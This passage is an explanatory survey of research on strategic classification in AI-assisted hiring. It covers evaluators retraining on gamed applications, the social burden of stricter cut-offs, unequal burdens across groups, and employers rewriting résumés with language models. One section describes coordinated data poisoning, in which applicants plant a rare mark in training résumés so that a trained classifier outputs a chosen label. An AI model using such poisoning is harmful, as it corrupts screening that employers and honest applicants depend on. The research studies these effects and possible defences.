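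The journal accepts 65% of papers in both outcomes, but the accepted papers have 40% less scientific value in the second, because the model assumes that an acceptance-seeking paper, once accepted, is worth 0.6 times as much as an exploratory one. If it were worth 1.2 times as much, the second outcome would be better. Nobody has estimated these numbers for a real conference, so the model shows only that such a trap is possible.

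If every volunteer reviews superficially, the journal would have to arrange careful reviews for more than 75% of papers to make exploratory research worthwhile. Paying reviewers to be careful can also end the bad practice, and the payments can stop once enough authors and reviewers have abandoned it. In one simulation that started with 80% of each group in the bad practice, the community returned to it when the payments stopped too early.

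In the main version of this model, an author's chance of acceptance doesn't depend on what other authors do. Liu and colleagues also tried a limit of 30 acceptances for every 100 submissions. When the community started with mostly exploratory research and careful review, almost all reviews were careful once it settled, but about a quarter of authors still aimed for acceptance. With so few places, exploratory research was no longer worth the extra effort for every author.

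## Retraining the evaluator on gamed applications

In most of the experiments so far, the judge stayed the same while applicants changed their text. An employer whose shortlists got worse would probably check how the last round of applicants turned out and fit a new rule to that data. Applicants would respond to the new rule, which would change the data again. Research on performative prediction is largely about whether this process settles on a stable rule, and whether that rule is any good.

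### Stable rules and optimal rules

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a rule by its parameters, θ, such as a cut-off or the weights in a formula. D(θ) is the data the evaluator sees while rule θ is in use. A loss function measures how wrong a rule is about each case, and Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of rule θ on the data that rule φ produces. The performative risk of a rule is its average loss on the data it produces itself:

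PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A rule is performatively optimal if no other rule has a lower performative risk. In the basic game, this is the rule Jury chooses in the Stackelberg equilibrium. A rule θ* is performatively stable if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)) over all θ, so an evaluator who refits to the data that θ* produced gets θ* again.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. In hiring terms, suppose some new hires have a certificate (X = 1) and the others don't (X = −1). The employer predicts that a hire will do well with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ measures how much the certificate reveals about ability and ε measures how strongly the prediction itself affects the outcome, perhaps because managers give better work to people they expect to succeed. The loss is the squared error.

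A stable θ has to equal μ + εθ, so it is μ/(1 − ε). The optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, an employer who starts at 0.2 and keeps refitting moves to 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable value of 0.25. At that value, 75% of certificate holders do well, as the employer predicts. At the optimal value of 0.33, the employer predicts 83% but only 77% do well. The average squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188), because the employer's overconfidence makes outcomes more lopsided and so easier to predict.

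*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes "learning", which means fitting a rule to current data, from "steering", which means moving the data to where prediction is easier. Retraining the evaluator is only learning, whereas the strict cut-off in the worked example is steering because it makes unqualified applicants give up.

### When retraining settles down

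Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives conditions under which repeated refitting converges to a single stable rule. It uses three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data change when the rule changes. If two rules are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart. (The distance between two sets of data is the average distance each point has to move to turn one set into the other, using the shortest moves.)
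- Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss function changes when the data change. For these two rules, the slopes differ by at most βεd.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature the loss function can have. The more sharply a valley curves, the less its lowest point moves when the ground tilts, so the two refitted rules are at most βεd/γ apart.

Therefore, if ε is less than γ/β, every refit brings the rule closer to the stable one. If εβ/γ is 0.5, each refit at least halves the remaining distance, so ten refits reduce it at least a thousandfold.

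Retraining can fail if any of these conditions is missing. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the evaluator predicts less than 1/2, and 0 otherwise. A tiny change in the prediction can then reverse the outcome. No stable prediction exists, and refitting alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Without strong convexity, retraining can fail even when the data barely respond. If the loss is a straight line, the best fit is at one end of the permitted range, and a slight change in the line's slope can move the best fit to the other end. Perdomo and colleagues also constructed failures for losses that aren't smooth and for sensitivities of γ/β or more.

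They tested this on data about 18,357 borrowers, simulating applicants who could change three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when features were hard to change, but never did when they were easy enough to change. It also failed in simulations based on the Kenyan phone experiment. The conditions are stricter than necessary, at least on the borrower data, where a more gradual method that adjusts the rule by one small step per round converged at low sensitivities even though none of them was low enough for the guarantee.

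A stable rule can still be a poor one. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal rules are close together when sensitivity is low. But *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) gives a simple case with a large gap. The evaluator predicts a number, and a higher prediction raises that number's average and spread. Retraining gets the average right but ignores the prediction's effect on the spread. If raising the prediction by 1 raises the average and the standard deviation by 0.5 each, retraining ends up with twice the lowest possible error.

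They also show that an evaluator who refits on the same number of cases each time may never fully settle on one rule, because the chance errors in each sample carry over into the next rule. Using a larger sample each round fixes this, as does raising the penalty for changing the rule each round.

### Refitting the cut-off in the worked example

In the earlier example of the employer with k = 5, applicants can raise their scores by up to 0.2. Suppose scores come in steps of 0.01 and the employer learns after each round how good every applicant was, including those it rejected. It then picks the cut-off that would have made the fewest mistakes on the scores it saw, and keeps the old one if there is a tie.

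It starts at 0.5, and everyone between 0.3 and 0.5 climbs to exactly 0.5. The employer finds that a fifth of all applicants scored 0.5 and that nearly all of them were unqualified. A cut-off of 0.51 would have kept them out, so it moves there. But in the next round the applicants between 0.31 and 0.51 climb to 0.51, and the employer has to move again. As the cut-off rises, the group that climbs to it contains more and more qualified people:

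| Cut-off in use | Unqualified applicants who climb to it | Qualified applicants who climb to it | What refitting does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 0% | raises it |
| 0.55 | 15% | 5% | raises it |
| 0.60 | 10% | 10% | leaves it |
| 0.65 | 5% | 15% | leaves it |
| 0.70 | 0% | 20% | leaves it |

(The percentages are shares of all applicants, rounded to ignore the width of a single step.)

After ten rounds the employer reaches a cut-off of 0.6 and stops. It still admits everyone above 0.4, so it gets 10% of applicants wrong. A cut-off of 0.7 would make no mistakes and is also stable, but the employer can't see this in its data. On the scores submitted when the cut-off was 0.6, a cut-off of 0.7 would have wrongly rejected every qualified applicant below 0.7, who make up 20% of all applicants. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers for this reason. The employer would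 have to use 0.7 for a round to find out how well it works.

Starting with a very strict rule doesn't help either. If the cut-off is 0.8, qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.6 can't reach it and don't try, so the employer sees that it has rejected good people. It then lowers the cut-off to 0.5 and gradually raises it to 0.6 again.

The data become more sensitive to the cut-off as rewriting gets easier. At k = 5, when the employer raises the cut-off by 0.01, most of the 20% of applicants who climb to it go 0.01 higher, which adds 0.002 to the average distance that scores move. The 1% of applicants at the bottom of that group give up and fall back by 0.2, which adds another 0.002. The total is 0.004, or 0.4 times the change in the cut-off. In general, the sensitivity is about 2/k as long as the group fits within the range of quality, so it rises from 0.4 at k = 5 to 1 at k = 2. The final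 error also grows. Retraining from 0.5 stops halfway to the right cut-off, at 0.5 + 1/(2k), and leaves 1/(2k) of applicants misclassified, or 25% at k = 2.

The convergence theorem requires a smooth, strongly convex loss, so it doesn't cover this example. The employer's loss is the number of mistakes, which changes in jumps as the cut-off moves. Low sensitivity therefore doesn't guarantee that retraining will converge here.

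Retraining settles in this case because every applicant games the rule. If a tenth of applicants never gamed it, the employer would gradually raise the cutoff to about 0.6, drop it back to 0.5 to admit the honest applicants it was rejecting, and then start raising it again. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that this cycle repeats indefinitely.

### How hard it is to find a stable rule

When retraining fails to find a stable rule, other methods may struggle too. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once εβ/γ rises slightly above 1, where the convergence guarantee ends, finding even an approximately stable rule is in general PPAD-complete. This means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem for which they consider a fast algorithm unlikely. The problem stays hard even with a squared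 loss and data that change linearly with the rule.

They also show that if an evaluator can learn only by trying a rule and seeing what rule refitting would produce, the number of trials it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about computers.

Finding the optimal rule in the game between Jury and Contestant was already known to be NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues add that it is hard even to find a rule that Jury can't improve by changing its verdict on any single application. (The problem is PLS-hard, where PLS is a standard class of local search problems.) How hard it is to find a stable rule in that game is still an open question, though they suspect it may be easier.

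These results matter most for rules with many parameters. An employer with a single cut-off could simply try several values and compare the outcomes, although each trial takes a round of hiring and time to see how the hires perform.

### When the evaluator is a prompted language model

A language-model judge with a fixed prompt doesn't learn from applicants, so it stays the same when they adapt to it. This doesn't make it performatively stable, because it may fit the new applications badly. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score freelancers' proposals, and the scores stopped predicting good work even though the questions stayed the same.

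A feedback loop can still form if the employer rewrites the prompt after a bad round. The theory fits this case only loosely, because it requires a measure of distance between rules, and adding one word to a prompt could change the scores more than adding a page. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a variant by Mofakhami and colleagues that measures the distance between two rules by how much their predictions differ, which would also work for prompts. But the theory also assumes that each new rule is the best fit to the latest data, and an employer who edits a prompt by hand may not check that it is better than the old one.

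The company that makes the model can also create this feedback loop, because it may train the model's next version on text that includes AI-written applications, or on ratings from users who like that style. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof by Bertrand and colleagues that models retrained partly on their own output stabilise if that output is a small enough share of the training data. But the proof is about the text a model produces, and a model that has stabilised could still be bad at ranking bookkeepers. The company also isn't trying to minimise any particular employer's hiring mistakes.

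An employer who uses past hires, either to train a model or as examples in the prompt, matches the theory most closely, but it sees only how the people it hired turned out. In the worked example, that is enough to raise the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6, because the disappointing people at the cut-off are all hires, but not to lower a cut-off that is too high. An employer who starts at 0.8 finds that everyone it hires is good, never learns about the qualified applicants it rejected, and stays at 0.8. It also gets 10% of applicants wrong, but all of its mistakes are rejections, which it could discover only by hiring some people it would normally turn down.

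Most employers are also too small to change how applicants write. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss "performative power", which is how far a firm can change people's data by changing its own rule. Suppose many employers use a cut-off of 0.5 and applicants write one résumé for all of them. An employer who switches to 0.51 on its own avoids nearly all the unqualified applicants, since nobody rewrites a résumé for one firm. The other employers have the same reason to switch, and once they do, applicants aim for 0.51. The cut-off keeps rising this way across the market until it reaches 0.6, and it stays there. No single employer gains by going to 0.7, because on its own it can't make unqualified applicants give up.

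A company that screens for many employers could have that power. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, all scored by machine-learning models from one vendor, pymetrics. Those models score applicants' performance in assessment games instead of text, but a widely used language-model judge could have similar reach.

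### Applicants who coordinate to change the rule

So far, applicants have responded to whatever rule they face. If an evaluator trains on their data, they can also try to change what it learns. One applicant among thousands can't change it much, but a group might.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, study a group that supplies a share α of the training data. Its members put the same unusual mark in their résumés, such as a rare character, and make sure that the mark appears alongside a label they want, such as "software developer". The aim is for the trained classifier to give that label to any résumé with the mark. If the classifier is the best possible fit to the data, the chance of success is at least

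1 − ξ(1 − α)/α,

where ξ is how often the mark occurs in ordinary résumés. For example, if one ordinary résumé in 10,000 has the mark and one in 1,000 belongs to a member, the chance is at least 90%. The group can be tiny as long as it greatly outnumbers the ordinary résumés with the same mark, because a perfect classifier judges marked résumés by the other marked résumés it has seen.

They tested this on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, with a small language model trained to tag each résumé with IT occupations. The mark was an unusual dash after every 20th word. When members could change both their résumés and their labels, fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés were enough to control the model's predictions.

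Job applicants can't normally choose their labels, since the employer decides who counts as a good hire. In a harder version of the experiment, only people who already had the desired label added the mark. About 10% of them had to take part before the model usually included the desired occupation among its tags, and it still did not reliably rank that occupation first. That 10% made up between 1% and 5% of all résumés, depending on the occupation. The mark's effect was limited because the rest of a résumé is strong evidence about someone's occupation. When Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues weakened that evidence by making some of the training labels random, the mark worked much better.

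Members also have a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose joining takes an applicant effort c, success is worth S to a member, and a nonmember still gets a share s of that value. Joining is worthwhile only if S is greater than c/(1 − s). With c = 0.1 and s = 0.8, the group must be large enough to succeed more than half the time before anyone has a selfish reason to join. If nonmembers can copy the mark into their own résumés, s is close to 1, and the group may never form without some other incentive.

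Two studies from 2025 found that these groups are also fragile. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) had two groups try to influence the same résumé classifier, each with its own mark and target occupation. In some cases, groups that succeeded nearly 100% of the time when acting alone succeeded only about 25% of the time when both were active. Real groups might not know about each other, so they could undermine each other by accident.

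*Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) looked at members who misunderstand the instructions, for example by using the wrong character or putting it in the wrong places. In some settings, enough of these mistakes reduced the success rate from nearly 100% to just under 60%. A group that made up 0.25% of the data, with 10% of members making mistakes, did better than a group twice as large with 40%. The paper's theory suggests that a second version of the mark does the most harm when it often overlaps with the intended one but points to a different label.

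An evaluator could probably counter the dash by removing unusual characters before training. A group that used an ordinary but rare phrase would be harder to stop. Neither tactic would work in this way against a judge that only follows a prompt, because the judge doesn't learn from the résumés it reads. If the employer adds the résumés of successful hires to the prompt as examples, those employees could in principle plant a phrase for later applicants to copy. But they would have to help strangers get jobs at their own firm, and none of these experiments tested whether a language model would learn the phrase from a handful of examples.

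## Social cost: what a stricter rule takes from qualified applicants

In the worked example, the rule that makes the employer accurate also forces qualified applicants who would honestly score between 0.5 and 0.7 to rewrite their applications. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to measure that burden.

An applicant's individual burden is the least they would have to spend to get accepted:

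b(x) = the minimum of c(x, x′) over all applications x′ that the rule accepts.

An applicant's burden, b(x), is the least they would have to spend to be accepted, so it is zero for anyone whose honest application passes. The social burden is the average of b(x) over all qualified applicants. With a cut-off of 0.9, a qualified applicant at 0.5 would have to spend twice what the job is worth, and the social burden includes the full amount even though nobody would spend it. Milli and colleagues preferred this to a measure of applicants' actual payoffs because it doesn't depend on how people respond to the rule. They left out unqualified applicants partly because acceptance can harm them, as when someone gets a loan they can't repay.

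### Why a more accurate rule raises the burden

Milli and colleagues prove that if the costs of changing an application are "outcome monotonic," an evaluator can't do better against gaming without raising the burden on qualified applicants. Let ℓ(x) be the probability that someone with application x is qualified. Costs are outcome monotonic if moving to an application with the same or a lower ℓ is free, and moving to one with a higher ℓ costs more the lower the starting ℓ and the higher the new one.

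The naive rule ignores gaming and accepts every application for which ℓ is at least 0.5. The proof that any more accurate rule has a higher burden takes three steps:

1. Every rule works like a cut-off on ℓ, for the same reason that one effort threshold is enough when costs are separable: only the cheapest accepted application matters, and here that is the one with the lowest ℓ.
2. A more accurate rule must have a higher cut-off than the naive one. The naive rule already admits everyone who is more likely than not to be qualified, along with some gamers who aren't. A lower cut-off would only let in more of those gamers.
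3. A higher cut-off makes acceptance at least as expensive for everyone. It improves accuracy only by keeping out people who used to get in, and for them acceptance now costs more than it is worth. Some people with those applications are qualified (the proof assumes that ℓ is never zero), so the average burden rises.

The worked example doesn't quite fit the definition, because its applicants are either certainly qualified or certainly not. The same argument works if the score takes the place of ℓ. With k = 5, the trade-off looks like this, with spending as a share of the job's value:

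| Cut-off | Applicants classified wrongly | Social burden | Average spending by unqualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Applicants as a whole spend the same amount of effort in every row. Whatever the cut-off, the fifth of applicants just below it work to reach it, each spending effort worth, on average, half the value of the job. A stricter rule shifts this wasted effort from unqualified applicants to qualified ones without increasing the total, although it could increase the total if quality were less evenly spread.

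The employer who kept retraining stopped at 0.6, which is less accurate but much easier on qualified applicants. Milli and colleagues show more generally that, under mild conditions, the stable cut-offs form a range with the Stackelberg cut-off at the top, so every other stable rule has a lower burden. They think evaluators should usually choose a cut-off between the naive one and the Stackelberg one. A university, for example, might drop a test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if it barely improves admissions.

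The trade-off can disappear when the assumption about costs does not hold. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) simulated applicants who could change either of two features. The standard rule that anticipates gaming classified 88.4% of them correctly. Another method reached 99.2% with a lower burden by telling applicants that any one of three rules might apply. With more than one feature, an evaluator can sometimes tighten a requirement that mostly unqualified applicants fail, instead of raising the standard for everyone.

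### Groups that pay more

A stricter rule can burden one group more than another if that group's qualified members start with lower scores or find it harder to raise them. Milli and colleagues illustrate the first case with grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make them, but so do careful applicants writing in a second language. If the employer penalises errors, these careful applicants start with lower scores and have to raise them more to be accepted.

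In both cases, the gap between the groups' burdens grows as the cut-off rises. If the only difference between the groups is that one has costs κ times as high as the other's, the gap is κ − 1 times the lower-cost group's burden.

Milli and colleagues also used 301,536 American credit scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, where lenders typically require 58 for their best rates. Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. If each extra point was assumed to be equally hard to gain, the gap in burden between the two groups kept widening as the cut-off rose, and it widened faster if points were assumed to be harder for black borrowers to gain. The difference in scores comes from the data, but the difficulty of raising a score is assumed, and nobody observed borrowers responding to a higher cut-off.

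*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that an evaluator can accept qualified people from two groups at the same rate and still burden them unequally. In the earlier example, where half of applicants have a reach of 0.1 and half a reach of 0.3, a cut-off of 0.6 admits every qualified applicant. But the weaker writers spend 10% of the job's value on average, compared with 3% for the stronger writers.

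Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that under any sensible cut-off, the evaluator wrongly admits only people from the group with lower manipulation costs and wrongly rejects only people from the group with higher ones. Separate cut-offs for each group would fix this, and *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) cites earlier work proposing them. But Hu and colleagues note that evaluators can rarely apply different rules to different groups, especially legally protected ones. Employers also seldom know which applicants are good at rewriting.

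Another remedy is to make rewriting easier for the group that finds it hard. Suppose the employer uses a cut-off of 0.6 when the weaker writers get a chatbot that raises their reach from 0.1 to 0.3. The employer can now move the cut-off to 0.8 and make no mistakes, but no applicant gains. The qualified weaker writers all still get in, but their average burden triples to 30%. The stronger writers' burden rises from 3% to 30%, and the unqualified stronger writers lose their places.

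If the employer had started at 0.8, the same chatbot would have helped the weaker writers, because those between 0.5 and 0.7 were qualified but couldn't reach the cut-off. The employer makes the same number of mistakes at 0.6 and 0.8, so either starting point is possible.

Hu and colleagues found the same paradox when the evaluator subsidizes applicants. In their example, the evaluator chooses to cover 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises the cut-off from 0.398 to 0.546. A member of that group who starts at 0.35 spent 47% of the value of acceptance before the change and spends 99% after it, even with the subsidy. Qualified members who start between 0.3 and 0.348 no longer get in. An evaluator can avoid this by offering the subsidy without raising the cut-off. Hu and colleagues also show that sometimes both groups and the evaluator would prefer that nobody could game the rule.

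Chatbots differ from this subsidy in that no evaluator decides who gets them, and unequal models can create gaps of their own.

### What cheaper rewriting does to the burden

The error-free cut-off in the worked example is 0.5 + 1/k. When k is 2 or more, qualified applicants within 1/k of 0.5 have to climb to reach it. They make up 2/k of all qualified applicants and spend half of the job's value on average. Averaged over the whole qualified group, the burden is therefore 1/k of the job's value, or 20% at k = 5 and 50% at k = 2.

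Below k = 2, the cut-off is above 1, so every qualified applicant has to climb. An applicant of quality q spends

k(0.5 + 1/k − q) = 1 − k(q − 0.5).

Qualified applicants have an average q of 0.75, so the burden is 1 − k/4. As k approaches zero, the burden approaches the full value of the job.

When rewriting gets easier (k falls), qualified applicants put more total effort into it, because the employer has to keep out applicants just below 0.5. To do that, it sets the cut-off where reaching it would take them as much effort as the job is worth. A qualified applicant at exactly 0.5 therefore puts in effort equal to the job's full value, whatever k is. Better applicants have less distance to cover, but the effort this saves them, k(q − 0.5), shrinks as k falls.

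In Frankel and Kartik's signaling model, making signaling easier leaves the wasted share unchanged because better applicants keep a proportional advantage, but adding competitors raises it. When N candidates compete for one prize, the share is (N − 1)/N in a simple case, or half with two candidates and 90% with ten. Easier applications could therefore increase waste in the model by attracting more candidates.

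All of this assumes that scores can keep rising. If they stop at 1, the employer can't ask for more than a perfect score, and below k = 2 the average qualified applicant spends only k/4 to get one:

| k | Burden with no ceiling | Burden if scores stop at 1 | Errors if scores stop at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 17% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
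| 0.1 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 50% |

With a ceiling, the burden peaks at k = 2 and then falls towards zero, but the employer can no longer tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar shift to pooling when AI can do most of a test and the employer doesn't redesign it.

Qualified applicants may even prefer the collapse. Suppose that k is 0.01 and there are places for half the pool. Without a ceiling, every qualified applicant gets a job but spends more than 99% of its value on getting it. With a ceiling, everyone submits a perfect text and the employer picks at random. Qualified applicants then have only a 50% chance of a job, but writing costs them almost nothing, so on average they keep about half of the job's value. Unqualified applicants also gain, and the employer bears the loss. Frankel and Kartik make a similar comparison for a labour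 market in which firms invest in the workers they hire. In that market, telling workers apart is worth the cost of signaling if they differ enough in ability, or if the better ones have a large enough cost advantage.

The data from Freelancer.com fit neither extreme. Each application took less time after ChatGPT, but employers received more than twice as many per job. Galdin and Silbert's averages imply that applicants together spent roughly 44 minutes on each job before ChatGPT and 69 minutes after, though the figures for time and volume cover slightly different periods. At $10 an hour, 69 minutes is worth $11.50, while the average bid before ChatGPT was $149. The applicants' time was therefore worth far less than the full value of the job, unless doing the work itself used up most of the pay.

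*Search Contests* (2026) models how spending could rise even when each attempt is cheap. N players compete for a prize worth W, and each pays c per attempt and keeps trying until satisfied with the result. In equilibrium each makes W/(Nc) attempts on average, so total spending is W whatever an attempt costs. With ten applicants and a $1,000 prize, each applicant would write an average of 100 drafts at $1 each, or 200 at 50 cents each. Few people would have the patience for that, but software could do it for them. The result presumably would not hold if many drafts got the same top mark, because a further attempt could not beat them.

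### Costs that the burden leaves out

The burden covers only what qualified applicants must spend changing their own applications. Other costs fall on employers, on applicants who refuse to game the evaluator, and on everyone in a more crowded contest. Some of these costs are waste, meaning time, money or output lost without anyone gaining it, and others are transfers from one person to another. If an unqualified applicant takes a qualified applicant's place, one loses roughly what the other gains, and the waste is the work the better hire would have done. Greenhouse's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that an automatic application tool costs about $20, most of which is probably a transfer to the tool's seller.

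Qian and Yu construct a case in which a hiring requirement is pure waste. Everyone gets better at inflating applications, while differences between applicants grow more slowly. The employer chooses on credentials alone but also requires a written report, with the standard set so that meeting it is just worthwhile for the least able writer with good credentials. The requirement doesn't change who gets hired, yet what applicants give up to meet it approaches the full value of the jobs. An employer who cares only about the quality of its hires has no reason either to keep the requirement or to drop it.

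The losses from wrong hires are hard to estimate. In Galdin and Silbert's simulated market, total gains fell by only about 1% when proposals became uninformative, but employers could still compare bids. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, 2025) gives some idea of how much employers miss when they rely on résumés. In two field experiments, candidates shortlisted with the help of an AI interview had pass rates 17.5 and 20 percentage points higher in a later human interview than those shortlisted from résumés alone. The interviewers didn't know how each candidate had been shortlisted. Both estimates are imprecise, and the second could be due to chance. The AI interview also burdens applicants, since 75% of those invited never completed it. Completion seemed to depend more on how motivated they were to find a job than on how well they were likely to do.

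More applications per post also mean more reading. At one minute each, the applications per hire that Walker cites would take nearly five hours to read, up from under two hours in early 2021. Josh Millet, who runs the hiring-test company Criteria, told Fortune (2026) that hiring teams spend more time on applications and learn less from each. A language-model judge can take over the reading, but the time saved has to be weighed against its mistakes. Walker also reports an estimate from the job site Indeed that employers take almost 25% longer to fill a role than before the pandemic, though AI may not be the reason.

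Estimates of the increase in volume vary widely. Fortune's July article reported that applications per recruiter rose 412% at Greenhouse's customers, while LinkedIn's chief executive says job seekers send 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). Applications per recruiter also rise when firms employ fewer recruiters, so the LinkedIn figure is probably closer to the change in applicants' behaviour. An extra application partly shifts chances from other applicants to the sender, but the time spent writing and reading it is wasted unless it leads to a better match.

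Finally, employers pass over honest applicants. Cawley (2026), in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, reports that 90% of recruiters in one study admitted turning away real candidates they had mistaken for AI. A recruiter who made this mistake only once is included in that 90%, so the share of applicants affected could still be small. In a survey that Walker cites, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people.

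These losses barely affect the burden, because it includes what a rewrite would have cost the applicant but leaves out what the applicant lost by not rewriting. At k = 0.01, with scores capped at 1, a qualified applicant who refuses to rewrite adds at most 0.5% of the job's value to the calculation, even though that applicant has no chance of getting the job if everyone else submits a perfect text.

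## An employer that rewrites every application itself

Qualified applicants who can't or won't use a chatbot lose places to applicants who do. An employer could give everyone the same help by rewriting each application before scoring it. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) analyses this idea with a version of strategic classification adapted to language models.

### Free and random rewriting

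In the basic game, applicants choose exactly which application to submit, and changing it takes money or effort. In this version, rewriting takes neither, and the result is partly random. A résumé consists of facts, such as years of experience, and style, such as vocabulary and grammar. A language model keeps the facts and replaces the style with a random draw that depends only on the model, so a clumsy original and a polished one are equally likely to end up well written. Each applicant then submits whichever version would score higher. Applicants don't know the scoring rule, but Cohen and colleagues assume that applicants can tell which version that is. This is plausible when one version is clumsy, but less so when both are polished.

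Applicants belong to a privileged or an unprivileged group. The groups are equally qualified and start with equally good résumés, but the privileged group has a better model for rewriting them. The employer can't see which group an applicant belongs to or whether they have used a model. It buys its scoring software, so it controls only the cut-off, which it sets as low as it can without accepting anyone unqualified. The employer in the worked example was less strict because it considered accepting an unqualified applicant as bad as rejecting a qualified one.

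"Better" here means stochastic dominance. Model A dominates model B if, for every résumé x and every non-decreasing function u,

E[u(A(x))] ≥ E[u(B(x))],

where A(x) and B(x) are the rewrites and E is the average over their random draws. (A function is non-decreasing if improving a feature never lowers it.) If style were a single number, this would mean that A is at least as likely as B to reach any given level. A can still produce the worse text on a particular occasion.

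The first theorem states that if the privileged group's model dominates the other group's, a privileged applicant is at least as likely to pass as an unprivileged applicant with the same original résumé. In the proof, u is 1 for a résumé that passes and 0 for one that fails. It is non-decreasing, and its average is the chance of passing.

Real models may not form such a neat order. When Pagan and colleagues had judges score cover letters alone, GPT-4o-mini's letters beat those of its successor, GPT-5-mini, by about half a point out of 10. When the judges also saw the CV, GPT-5-mini's letters did better. Neither model dominates the other if their ranking depends on what else the judge reads.

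### The two-ticket scheme

The scheme gives every applicant a second chance, or "ticket":

1. The employer chooses a cut-off and a language model of its own.
2. Each applicant submits an original or rewritten résumé.
3. The employer's model rewrites whatever it receives, and the employer scores both versions.
4. The applicant gets in if either version reaches the cut-off.

This is cheap. At the GPT-4o prices that Cohen and colleagues list, rewriting 291 résumés of about 700 words each would cost roughly $2.

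Suppose an applicant's original résumé would fail. If g is the chance that the applicant's own rewrite passes and h is the chance that the employer's does, the chance of getting in is

1 − (1 − g)(1 − h).

If g is 0.6 with the better model and 0.2 with the worse one, the gap between the groups is 40 percentage points. With h = 0.5, the chances rise to 80% and 60%, so the gap halves to 20 points. In general, the second ticket multiplies the gap by 1 − h.

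The main theorem is that, if the cut-off doesn't move, the scheme never widens the gap for any résumé and never lowers the share of qualified applicants accepted from either group. The condition matters because the employer might respond to better-written applications by raising the cut-off, as in the subsidy paradox that Hu and colleagues found. Cohen and colleagues prove that the cut-off doesn't move if the privileged group's model dominates the employer's. To keep out everyone unqualified, the cut-off must already be as high as the luckiest unqualified applicant could score with the privileged group's model, and the employer's weaker model can't give an unqualified applicant a higher score than that.

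In their example, honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and applicants at 5 or above are qualified. The privileged group's model adds one point and the other group has no model. The employer has to set the cut-off at 6, so it accepts every qualified privileged applicant but only 80% of the qualified applicants in the other group. If the employer's own model brings every résumé to one point above its honest score, including those that already had the extra point, a cut-off of 6 accepts exactly the qualified applicants in both groups.

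A stronger model can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the employer's model adds three points one time in ten and one point otherwise. An unqualified applicant just below 5 might now score almost 8, so the cut-off has to rise to 8. Qualified applicants at 7 or above still get in, but those between 5 and 7 get in only one time in ten. The employer then accepts 64% of qualified applicants from each group, down from 100% and 80%.

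If the number of places is fixed, the cut-off must also move, but the scheme can still help. In the earlier example with places for half the pool and reaches of 0.1 and 0.3, rewriting every résumé to score 0.3 above its honest score would raise the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.8 and remove the employer's mistakes. The better writers with honest scores between 0.4 and 0.5 would lose their places to worse writers with honest scores between 0.5 and 0.6.

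### More tickets

An employer could also rewrite each résumé n times and keep the best version. Each rewrite multiplies the gap by 1 − h, so if h = 0.5, five rewrites reduce a gap of 40 points to about one point. With enough rewrites, almost all applicants whose facts give them any chance of passing will pass, whichever model they used.

This theorem requires the employer's model to dominate the privileged group's, which is the reverse of the condition that keeps the cut-off from changing. Both conditions hold only if the two models are exactly as good as each other, as when they are the same model. The proof needs the theorem's condition only for applicants who could pass with their own model's help but never with the employer's.

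Endless rewriting is risky if the cut-off is even slightly too low. An unqualified applicant whose rewrites pass one time in 100 would get in 63% of the time after 100 rewrites. The theorem also assumes that each rewrite is independent of the others, but in Cohen and colleagues' tests a second rewrite changed little. If later rewrites mostly repeat the first, an applicant who fails once will probably keep failing.

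In this model, the employer could make the groups equal faster by scoring only its own rewrite. The rewrite doesn't depend on the submitted wording, so the applicant's choice of model would stop mattering at once. Cohen and colleagues keep the submitted version because rewriting sometimes lowers a score, and they don't want the scheme to harm anyone.

### The test on 520 résumés

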